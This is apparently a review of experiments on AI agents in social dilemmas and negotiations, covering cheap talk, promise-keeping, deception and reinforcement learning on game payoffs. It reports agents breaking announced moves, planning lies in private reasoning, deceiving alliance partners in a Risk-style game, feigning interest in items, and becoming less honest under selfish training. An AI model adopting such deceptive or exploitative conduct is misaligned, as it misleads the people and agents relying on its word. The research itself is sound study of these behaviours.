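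El Mir and colleagues also added a liar that always announced "stag" and always hunted hare, so the group could never catch the stag. The share of the other agents hunting the stag fell from 98 percent in the first round to 43 percent in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek agents mostly switched to hares permanently after the first betrayal and earned 2.42 points per round. Qwen and Llama agents mostly kept trying for the stag and earned 0.45. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the study, also tended to switch permanently. The honest agents averaged 1.5 points per round, half what they would have earned by ignoring the messages and always hunting hares.

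### Fisheries and shared funds

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, an early experiment with free conversation. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches in private, learn what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so each agent can take 10 tons every month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture or clean water.

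Of the 15 models tested, GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53 percent of its runs. Several others, including Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku, used up the resource in the first month. The agents first talked after that month's harvest, so talk could not have helped these models.

Piatti and colleagues removed conversation only for the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of their runs. Without it, these agents' overuse of the resource rose by 22 percent. In most conversations the agents had settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one, so talk may have helped them work out the limit as well as agree to respect it. Even the best models picked a sustainable catch no more than 30 percent of the time when asked to choose one on their own. Adding one sentence to each agent's memory that stated the limit and what would happen if everyone exceeded it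 extended survival by four months on average.

Newer models can often find a fair contribution without talking. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to put a total of 120 units into a common fund. If they failed, everyone risked losing whatever they had kept. The players couldn't exchange messages, but four of the five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, still contributed close to the fair share of 20 units at every risk level above zero.

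Talk could hardly have raised these contributions, and raising them wouldn't always have been an improvement. If the risk of loss is 20 percent, a player who contributes nothing keeps 32 units on average, while one who contributes a fair share keeps 20. Some silent groups failed to coordinate at the end. Agents running on Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so their groups reached the target in only 2 percent of games. When one such agent played with five running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the group reached the target in 11 of 30 games instead of all of them. A reminder before the last round might have prevented these failures, but Huynh and colleagues didn't test one.

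When agents can punish each other, talk can raise contributions and still leave them poorer on average. Madmoun and Lahlou ran a ten-round public goods game in which four agents each got 20 tokens per round and could spend 1 token to deduct 3 from another player. When contributions were multiplied by 1.6, messages raised them from 48 to 71 percent of the maximum. But the average payoff fell from 184 tokens to 128, below the 200 each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The contribution rates imply average payoffs before punishment of about 285 tokens with messages and 258 without. Punishment therefore seems to have cost the talking agents about 160 tokens each, roughly twice what it cost the silent ones.

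When contributions were multiplied by 4, messages raised them from 55 to 100 percent, and payoffs rose too. But this was no longer a social dilemma, because the multiplied contributions were split equally among four agents. Each agent got back 1 token for every token it contributed, so it lost nothing by contributing. The reported payoff of 480 tokens is puzzling, because ten rounds of full contributions should have brought 800.

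### When every agent is the same

Most of these experiments pair a model with copies of itself, so the agents can all make the same mistake at once, which rarely happens in human groups. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards. Anthropic's explanation is that agents with the same model, similar instructions and a similar history tend to make the same choice.

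Anthropic gives no figures for this game and no comparison with a game played without talk, so the observation doesn't show that talk caused the defections. Copies of a model can also make the same moves without talking. In the silent harmony games of Lorè and colleagues, both Qwen agents changed their move every round in 591 of 600 games. In nearly three-quarters of those games, both cooperated in one round and both defected in the next.

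If two copies always make the same move, they get either 3 points each for cooperating or 1 point each for defecting, so cooperation is better. Messages give them a chance to agree to cooperate, as the neutral Gemma agents did after both had defected. But messages can also help them agree to defect, and then there is no agent with a different view to object.

### Does talk strengthen the disposition an agent already has?

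Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that communication amplifies an agent's disposition instead of making all agents more cooperative. The deceivers in their apple game fit this conclusion, but the design partly guarantees that result, because an instruction to consider misleading the opponent has much less effect on an agent that can't speak.

Buscemi and colleagues provide some independent support. In the last round of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, two "selfish" DeepSeek agents cooperated at least 88 percent of the time when they exchanged numbers, but only 18 percent of the time when they wrote in English. In single games, selfish pairs of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 53 percent of the time with decimal numbers and 2 percent with English. Writing in English seems to have brought both models closer to the character they were told to play. This amplification is common but not universal.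 Selfish GPT-4o agents cooperated more in single prisoner's dilemmas when they could use English, and the neutral newcomer in the apple game became less exploitative.

The structure of the game explains more of the results. Talk is most useful to agents that would gain from mutual cooperation but doubt each other, as in a stag hunt or after an accidental defection. Talk is fairly safe if agents can stop cooperating with a liar, as in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. If they can't exclude a liar from the benefits of cooperation, the liar can use talk to persuade the others to do its share of the work. These conclusions rest mainly on experiments with small or older models, and none of the comparisons between talk and silence used a leading model of late 2026.

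Being able to send messages also does little when agents don't use them to help each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that required information held by the others. Asking and answering cost nothing, and the prompt told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Groups running on OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent of the tasks that a perfect group would have, compared with 50 percent for groups running on the weaker o3-mini.

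To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95 percent of the maximum. When a program made every request and o3 only answered them, o3 reached 15 percent. The agents knew how to do the work but often didn't pass on what the others needed. A small bonus for each truthful answer substantially improved the performance of models with this problem.

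## Do AI agents keep their promises?

Whether an AI agent keeps its word depends heavily on the game. *When Agents Lie* (Shi and colleagues, July 2026) reported that agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement they made in one repeated game but broke 62 percent of those they made in another. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), by largely the same group, reported that nine other models broke 56.6 percent of their announcements. But the experimenters wrote those announcements, so this result is weak evidence about promises that agents make themselves.

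### Lies, changes of mind and mistakes

An agent lies about its future action if it announces a move that it doesn't intend to make. Unlike a false statement of fact, such as a seller's claim about quality, the announcement is a lie only because of the agent's intention. An agent can also announce a move sincerely and then change its mind after hearing what the others plan to do, so an experimenter who compares only the announcement with the action can't tell a lie from a change of mind.

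Mistakes also cause mismatches between what agents say and what they do. In one of the April games, Qwen3-30B had announced that it would catch no fish. It reasoned that catching any would break its promise and concluded that zero was the best choice, but caught five. *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of apologies between agents, describes a Claude agent that misread its game and referred to mutual defection as cooperation.

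An agent can also promise something that it cannot do. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that offers to remind the user tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes. Without tools or any information about their own limits, four small open models made such promises, or falsely reported the job as done, in 45.9 percent of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 percent. This problem doesn't arise in Shi and colleagues' games, where agents are able to make any move they announce.

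### Where the 56.6 percent comes from

The April study covered six games, each played once in groups of three to five. Only one model made a decision in each scenario. Shi and colleagues told it in the prompt what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked for its actual move. They asked five times, took the most common answer and counted it as a lie if it differed from the model's announcement.

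They sorted these lies by their effect on the agent's own payoff and on the group, assuming that everyone else kept their word. Take their public goods game with three players, who have 5 tokens each. The experimenters multiply all contributions by 1.5 and share them equally. If all three players announce 3 tokens and keep their word, each ends up with

(5 − 3) + 1.5 × 9 ÷ 3 = 6.5.

A player who gives nothing while the others give 3 tokens each gets 5 + 1.5 × 6 ÷ 3 = 8. That lie is selfish, because it raises the player's payoff and lowers total contributions. A player who gives all 5 tokens gets only 5.5 but raises the total, which makes the lie altruistic. No other kind of lie is possible here, because each extra token given lowers the giver's payoff by half a token and raises the total.

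The other two classes occur in the fishing game. Each of the three players can catch up to 5 fish. If the total exceeds 9, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing.

| Game | Announced | Others announced | Actual move | Own payoff, honest → actual | Effect on the group | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | give 3 | 3 each | give 0 | 6.5 → 8 | smaller pool | selfish |
| Public goods | give 3 | 3 each | give 5 | 6.5 → 5.5 | larger pool | altruistic |
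| Fishing | catch 2 | 4 each | catch 1 | 0 → 1 | lake saved | win-win |
| Fishing | catch 1 | 4 each | catch 3 | 1 → 0 | lake destroyed | sabotaging |

On average across the published rates, the 56.6 percent consists of win-win lies in about 29 percent of all scenarios, selfish lies in 16 percent, sabotaging lies in 9 percent and altruistic lies in 3 percent. Selfish lies, where the agent gains and the group loses, are the kind people usually worry about, and they made up only a little over a quarter of the broken promises.

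Many win-win lies are good coordination. In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, and the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. A player that announced 5 when the others announced 2 would waste effort by keeping its word. GPT-5 departed from its announcement in 83 percent of these scenarios, and every departure was win-win.

A broken promise labeled win-win can also leave everyone worse off, because the label is based on what happens when only one agent breaks its promise. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses 5 points if nobody volunteers, and each player would prefer someone else to do it. When three players have all announced that they will volunteer, any one of them can back out harmlessly, but if all three do, everyone loses points. In the first round of the July study, 98 percent of the agents running on Llama 4 Maverick announced that they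 would volunteer, but none did, and they all lost 5 points.

### How much did the models care about their promises?

The models broke 56.6 percent of their promises overall, only about 10 percentage points below the rate expected from an agent that ignored its own announcements. Such an agent would still keep some promises by chance. The experimenters assigned each possible announcement equally often, so it would break half its promises in the three games with two moves and five-sixths in the three games with six moves, an average of 66.7 percent.

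| Model | Promises broken | Broken promises with no mention of the announcement in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 59% |

GPT-5-mini broke promises as often as an indifferent agent would in every game and group size. In the public goods game, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke every promise to contribute, while Qwen3-30B kept all of its promises. Qwen3-30B's record may reflect weak reasoning as much as honesty. In the weakest-link game, it passed up nearly every chance to help itself and the group by changing its move, and its five answers to the same question agreed less often than any other model's.

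Shi and colleagues conclude that most models broke promises without saying in their reasoning that they were doing so. They had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. By their count, 49.6 percent did not mention the promise, and another 4 percent mentioned it without acknowledging the change. But the share with no mention exceeded half for only three of the nine models, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano accounted for 45 percent of these cases. The prompt asked for "brief reasoning", and some providers filter what they show of a model's reasoning, so a model may have been aware of a promise that its visible reasoning doesn't mention.

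Reasoning that does mention the promise can also mislead. In one case, the experimenters had chosen Claude Sonnet 4.5's announcement of a zero catch, but the model made up a motive for it, explaining that it had announced zero "to encourage others to catch more".

The April results show that these models often give little weight to a sentence in the prompt about what they have announced, but they show little else about trustworthiness. Breaking the promise is the dominant choice in a single round of the public goods game and one other game, so theory predicts it. The prompt also told the model to maximise its payoff, and there was no other agent to deceive. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own too. But in Vanberg's experiment, students were less likely to keep a promise somebody else had made than one of their own.

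### Promises in the agents' own words

The July study let five agents write their own announcements in the same six games, over ten rounds. These are the shares of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model:

| Game | Conflict | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | an equally split bill rewards whoever orders the expensive dish | 97% | 27% | 98% |
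| El Farol bar | the bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishing | the lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | someone must give up a small gain | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | free riders share the pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | the lowest effort sets the reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

The agents' private plans help separate lies from changes of mind. On average, agents broke 49 percent of their announcements, and their plans show that they had already planned about four-fifths of those breaches. But in the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned under 5 percent of its breaches and mostly changed its move after hearing the others.

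The prompts may have encouraged planned lies. Each agent had to write what it intended to do and, separately, what it would say, and the prompts later included a reminder that its "ACTUAL" choice was private. The plans are also text that the model wrote on request, so they may not show how it reached its decision.

Some planned lies were not betrayals. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents repeatedly said they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so each earned almost the full 3 points available from cooperation. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about as often, but they always ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 points each.

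In the public goods game, agents broke fewer promises over time, either because they started contributing or because they stopped promising to. GPT-5.2 agents broke 97 percent of their announcements in the first round and 5 percent in the last, while Claude agents went from 100 to 8 percent. The payoffs imply that GPT-5.2 agents were contributing almost nothing by the end, so they had become honest about not contributing. Claude agents had gone from contributing nothing to contributing about 2 of their 5 tokens on average.

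Agents kept their word much more often in the 20-round public goods games of Seyedin and colleagues. Qwen Plus broke 13.3 percent of its explicit promises, and each of the other five models broke promises at about a tenth of that rate or less. Seyedin and colleagues ignored small shortfalls, whereas Shi and colleagues counted any mismatch. The prompt used by Seyedin and colleagues also appears to request the message and the contribution in a single reply, which would give an agent no chance to reconsider after reading the others' messages.

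Agents kept private deals in the same games far less often. In some versions, the agents elected a manager who could reward and punish them, and candidates offered rewards for votes. Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from start to finish, both sides kept their word in only 18 percent. Voters broke 39 percent and managers broke 33 percent. When the manager's job also came with a salary, three models that had never offered such deals began to do so.

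*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested promises in a longer contest modelled on the board game Risk. Four players, each with a secret objective, fight over a map and negotiate in private between attacks. They can agree to share information, send troops or refrain from attacking each other, but nothing enforces these deals.

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed through on 77.7 percent of its agreements, compared with 70.2 percent for a mixture of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, and 65.4 percent for people who played against AI opponents. But Gemini's private reasoning showed deception in 31.2 percent of its negotiations, compared with 20.2 percent for the mixture. An agent can keep its agreements and still deceive its partner, for instance by hiding a conflicting objective.

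### Do partners stop believing liars?

Agents often notice broken promises and lower their trust. Among Claude agents in the July study's public goods game, the average trust rating rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5 as they began to keep their word. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents in the diner's dilemma, nearly all the agents said they would order the cheap dish in the first round but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and trust had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0, although their earnings stayed at 2 points per round. The ratings measured how accurate an agent's words were rather than how cooperative it was.

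Llama 4 Maverick didn't protect itself in the same way. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents in the diner's dilemma earned 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. The gaps lasted all ten rounds and were wider when Llama made its announcement last, after hearing the others. Shi and colleagues think Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk.

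One result from the same paper is hard to reconcile with this explanation. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 points per round and the GPT-5.2 agents earned 1.53. Llama may therefore be less consistently gullible than the single-agent results suggest.

Deception also helped in the conquest game. When O'Neill and colleagues told an agent to deceive if necessary, the share of its negotiations involving deception rose from 21 to 83 percent. Its win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 percent, so its opponents can't have distrusted it enough to cancel the advantage. They may have had little chance to catch it lying, because players see only part of the map and the agent still kept 62 percent of its agreements.

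Even an obvious betrayal didn't always end an alliance. In one game, a player called Yellow pretended to forgive Blue for a betrayal, re-formed their alliance and used Blue's support, then betrayed Blue and won. *From Apology to Action* describes apologies and peaceful messages that were sometimes followed by cooperation and sometimes by defection. In one example, a GPT-5.5 agent wrote that it wanted to rebuild trust, and both players then cooperated. In another, a Claude agent proposed mutual cooperation but defected while its partner cooperated. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often an apology is sincere.

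### What could make a promise credible?

A large enough penalty, like an enforceable contract, can make a promise self-committing. In the public goods example, a player who promised 3 tokens gained 1.5 by giving none. A fine of 0.6 for each missing token would total 1.8, so the player would do better by keeping the promise. Shi et al. and O'Neill et al. both leave penalties for broken promises to future work.

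Seyedin and colleagues tested a similar remedy, a manager who sees every contribution and can spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment. Each token spent takes 3 from the punished agent. With a manager, Grok 3 contributed in every round, up from 16 percent of rounds without one. Qwen Plus went from never contributing to contributing in 56 to 76 percent of rounds, but 13 to 33 percent of its promises were still false. The manager's power to punish agents for giving too little seems to have changed Qwen's contributions more than its honesty.

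Some models broke slightly fewer promises when punishment was public. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 broke none when everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, but broke 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 percent of their promises, respectively, when punished agents saw only that they had lost tokens. Qwen Plus broke about 21 percent in both conditions. Each condition had only five runs, so the small differences could be noise.

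Making a promise in front of everyone may also help. In games without a manager, agents contributed something in 59 percent of cases without messages, 70 percent with private messages alone and 92 percent with public messages. Seyedin and colleagues suggest that public messages create norms, while private ones encourage side deals. But their results can vary a lot between sets of games with the same rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96 percent of cases in one set of games without messages and 55.5 percent in another.

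Agents can also enforce cooperation themselves by giving up some of their own earnings. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could choose to join a group whose members could punish free riders. Even with this option, models with stronger reasoning cooperated less, so better reasoning alone may not make agents more reliable partners.

Tewolde and colleagues compared several remedies directly, using six models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their agents exchanged no free-form promises, so the experiment measures cooperation rather than honesty. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the scores after simulated evolution favoured the more successful models.

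| Rule | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, no remedy | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 59 | 99 |
| New partners, with their past moves visible | 32 | not calculated |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' moves visible too | 23 | not calculated |
| Mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70 | 100 |
| Enforceable payment contract | 80 | 100 |

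In theory, each of these remedies can support full cooperation if agents see enough of the past and expect enough future rounds. Reputation worked poorly partly because the agents didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated with someone else than with one who had no history. Markets that rely on agents' records could have the same problem, since a good record does little for an agent if others don't respond to it.

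Contracts worked best in the mixed population. The contract that won the agents' vote took effect only if every player accepted it, and at least one proposal usually had everyone's approval. But the payments left some agents better off than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 on this scale, more than it would have earned from universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56. An enforceable contract removes the need to trust the other side's word, but an agent can still lose out by accepting poor terms.

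## What happens to communication when agents are trained on the game's payoffs?

Training a model on the points it earns rewards honesty only when honesty earns points. Selfish agents learned to mislead partners that believed them. When both sides were selfish and learning, their messages tended to stop having any effect. Agents trained on the two sides' combined payoff communicated well, but selfish agents could exploit them. All of this evidence comes from small or old models, because training costs far more than prompting.

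### How a payoff changes what an agent writes

In reinforcement learning, the model plays a game, writing messages and choosing moves, and a program calculates its payoff. The training algorithm compares the payoff with a baseline, such as the average from other runs of the same game. It then adjusts the model's weights so that the words and moves the model produced become slightly more likely in similar situations if the payoff was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below. This repeats, usually for thousands of games.

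In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) credit each run with its score minus the average score of the other runs. If a model plays the same one-round negotiation four times and earns 10, 6, 4 and 0 points, the best run gets a credit of 10 − (6 + 4 + 0) ÷ 3, or about +6.7, and the worst gets about −6.7. Every word in a turn receives the same credit, so if the best run contained a greeting, a false claim and a good offer, all three become more likely.

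Training on the game's payoffs does not check whether an agent's claim was true. It can still favor honesty, but only if lies lower the agent's later payoffs and the algorithm counts those payoffs when it assigns credit.

What an agent learns depends on its training partner. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against a rival, with no messages between them. Against copies of itself, the model learned a fixed markup and ignored the rival's price. Against a rival that copied the model's last price, it learned to keep prices high but never to punish undercutting. Against a rival that undercut it, it learned to match the cuts, which made a 10 percent cut unprofitable in four of nine runs. When the training algorithm gave no credit for later periods, the model didn't learn to respond to the same rival.

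The model never learned to start the price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival, because it rarely tried one. By the same logic, an agent will learn to keep promises only if it sometimes keeps them during training and its training partner punishes broken ones.

Messages can lose their value when both agents are learning. If the sender begins to lie, the receiver earns more by ignoring the messages than by believing them, so it learns to ignore them. The sender then earns the same whatever it writes, so training no longer pushes its messages towards truth or falsehood. The agents have reached a babbling equilibrium, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) equates with a channel that the agents ignore.

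*The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) proves that an informative language can still emerge in Crawford and Sobel's game with a biased sender if the receiver learns faster than the sender.

### Hats, books and invented symbols

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to negotiate in English. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. The whole collection is worth 10 points to each player, but they value the individual items differently and can't see each other's values. After chatting, each player separately records what they agreed, and both get nothing if the records conflict.

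The agent, a neural network far smaller than today's language models, first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. Lewis and colleagues then trained it to raise its own score in 4,086 simulated conversations against a frozen copy of the imitation-trained network. Another version also planned ahead by drafting ten replies, simulating five continuations of each, and sending the reply with the best average result. The table gives the agent's average score first and its partner's second.

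| Agent | Against the frozen imitator | Against people | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4, 5.5 | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Trained on its score | 7.1, 4.2 | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Trained, with planning | 8.3, 4.2 | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

Against the imitator, the trained agents earned more and reached agreement slightly more often. Against people, the combined score fell from 10.5 points to 9.3, and to 8.8 with planning. The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and people often preferred no deal to giving in. The imitator hadn't reacted that way, so the agents had no chance to learn that stubbornness could lose them a deal.

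Some agents also seemed to feign interest in items they didn't value. In one conversation, the agent valued only the hats. It first offered the person just the ball and asked for everything else, including four books. When the person refused, it settled for the hats alone, which gave it the maximum 10 points and the person 6. Lewis and colleagues call this learned deceit, but an agent that simply opened by asking for too much would produce the same conversation. They report numerous cases but don't say how often the agents did this or how often the imitator did the same.

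The agents' English also changed. Lewis and colleagues kept the partner agent fixed because conversations diverged from human language when both sides learned. They also went back to training on human conversations after every four reinforcement-learning updates. Even so, the agents often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. In the human conversations, such words usually came just before a deal, so the agents may have learned to use them to get one. The study has no version without messages, so we can't tell how much the messages contributed.

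Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, did include a silent version. Their agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries, again with private values. They knew no human language but could send strings of arbitrary symbols, whose meanings they would have to invent. At each turn an agent also made a proposal, which the experimenters could show to the other agent or hide. Either agent could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal, even a hidden one.

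Selfish agents were trained on their own payoff, and prosocial agents were trained on the sum of both agents' payoffs. The table shows the two agents' combined payoff as a fraction of the maximum possible, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Training reward | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Combined payoff | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

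Exchanging symbols did not help the selfish agents, which mostly repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess each agent's private values from the messages. It was right 21 and 25 percent of the time for the two selfish agents, compared with 20 percent without messages. For the prosocial agents, it was right 26 percent of the time about the agent that moved first and 81 percent about the second. The second agent had learned to describe its values, and the first used that description to choose a division.

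Selfish agents did benefit from seeing proposals, which have a fixed meaning and bind the proposer if the other side accepts.

Training agents on their combined payoff had a larger effect than letting them communicate. It raised efficiency by 18 points without communication, and letting the agents exchange symbols then added 4. Agents trained this way can already do well without communicating if one of them takes everything it values, which leaves little room for communication to help.

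Cao and colleagues cite Crawford and Sobel as predicting no communication once interests diverge, but Crawford and Sobel's theorem allows partial communication when interests diverge only a little. Cao and colleagues also suggest that selfish agents might learn to communicate if they met repeatedly and could punish lies. However, the 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* cites similar failures from 2019 among selfish agents in social dilemmas that unfold over many moves, so more interaction may not be enough by itself.

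### Language models that train on their own deals

A language model doesn't need to invent a language, so its partner can understand it from the start. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained GPT-3.5 on the game with books, hats and balls under three rewards:

reward = own score + λ × partner's score.

With λ = 1, both players want the highest combined score. With λ = 0, each wants only its own points, and with λ = −1, each gains whatever the other loses. The model played 500 games against itself, and Liao and colleagues then trained it to imitate only the conversations with above-average rewards. They repeated this up to ten times.

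| | Own score (λ = 0) | Combined score (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward with a copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Average reward with people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Agreement with a copy | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Inconsistent messages | 27% → 6% | 24% → 4% |

After training, two copies of a selfish agent earned 11.6 points between them, close to the 12.1 earned by a cooperative pair. Almost all the improvement came from reaching valid agreements. When selfish agents played with people, training did not raise their scores in games that ended in a deal. With λ = −1, the model reached more agreements with copies of itself but did no better against GPT-4.

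The fall in inconsistent messages under selfish training could have happened without the model becoming more honest. GPT-4, which did the counting, put lies about values in the same category as impossible proposals and proposals that broke an agreement, and the untrained model made many such mistakes. Conversations grew shorter under the selfish reward and longer under the combined one, where agents often told each other their exact values. Liao and colleagues didn't test a silent version, in which players would have had to guess a matching division.

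In more recent experiments, which started with a model that could already bargain, selfish training lowered honesty. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in their grocery negotiations, rewarding it with its share of the available gain, or zero if there was no deal. They first trained one role at a time against a frozen, untrained partner.

Trained sellers raised the price by 35 or 47 percent of the available gain, depending on the algorithm. With the more aggressive algorithm, the average price was higher than the most the buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money. The sellers' honesty fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points on the judge's scale from 0 to 4. Trained buyers pushed the price down by about 45 percent of the gain, and their honesty fell by about 0.35 points.

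They also trained one model to play both roles against itself, which made sellers less dishonest than training against a frozen buyer did. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers' honesty fell by 0.24 to 0.43 points if the buyer was also learning and by 0.74 to 0.85 if it was frozen. That fits the idea that lying works best against a partner that can't adapt, though the two kinds of training also differed in other ways. Joint training still reduced the two sides' total gain, by up to 14 percentage points in some conditions, because more negotiations failed.

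Miceli-Barone and colleagues then removed the messages from negotiations between agents they had trained. In one condition, the trained buyers' price advantage shrank from 22 percent of the gain to 1 percent, so the advantage had depended on text. Trained sellers still got higher prices but closed only 2.5 percent of deals, down from 63 percent. Their offers were aggressive, and text apparently helped get them accepted. Agents trained without messages from the start might have learned to bargain differently.

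The judge scoring honesty saw the offers as well as the messages, so a lower score may partly reflect tougher prices rather than more misleading words. In one example, the jointly trained model wrote almost the same pleasantries as the untrained one but made far more aggressive offers.

Such training can work on larger models too. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model moved from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion. By the end, it captured more than twice as much of the gain as GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort.

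A reward can also teach agents bad habits if it misses a relevant distinction. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Qwen3 models first imitated synthetic negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gain but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed leading model then restored the number of deals but reversed some of the increase in share. The paper attributes this to a reward that did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal.

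### A game in which honest messages pay

Piche and colleagues designed a game, Trust-and-Split, that two players can play well only by communicating. In each of ten rounds, they divide 10 coins. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message of any kind, and then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims total more than 10, the players divide the coins in proportion to their claims. Both players see each other's hand and claim before the next round.

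If the players honestly reveal their hands and the winner takes all the coins, they earn 100 points in total, an average of 50 each. If both claim all the coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

Piche and colleagues never ran this game without messages. They did run a game without communication, but it has different items and publicly known values, so it isn't a control. We can still work out from the rules how well silent players could do. If the hands are random, silent players can't tell who values the coins more. A coin is then worth 5.5 points on average whoever gets it, so however they divide the coins, they can't average more than 27.5 points per player. A pair that averages more than this must be using its messages to reveal who has the winning hand.

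The researchers trained agents in three ways. One group learned from its own payoff and another from the sum of both payoffs. A third used Advantage Alignment, a method that takes the partner's learning into account. Its credit for a turn is, leaving out discounting,

own advantage + β × partner's advantage × sum of own earlier advantages.

An advantage here is a payoff minus the baseline, and β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose β is 1 and a generous claim lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 3. If the agent's advantages from earlier rounds add up to +2, the claim's credit is −1 + 3 × 2 = +5, and the agent becomes more likely to make such claims. If they add up to −2, the credit is −1 − 3 × 2 = −7, and the agent becomes less likely to make them. The agent therefore learns to reward partners that treat it well and punish those that don't. The algorithm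 needs the partner's payoffs during training, but the trained agent doesn't.

These are the average points per round when Qwen2.5-7B agents trained in different ways played each other:

| First agent's training | Second agent's training | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| own payoff | own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| combined payoff | combined payoff | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| combined payoff | own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
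| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | combined payoff | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The selfish agents earned exactly what silent players could have earned. Piche and colleagues observed that such agents honestly stated their hands but still claimed all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, since neither agent's claim depended on the other's message. They may have kept the original model's tendency to be honest.

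Agents trained on the combined payoff gained almost the full benefit of communication, but they had no defence against a selfish partner. They earned 17.5 points against one, less than the 25 they would have averaged by claiming every coin when they had the winning hand and none when they didn't.

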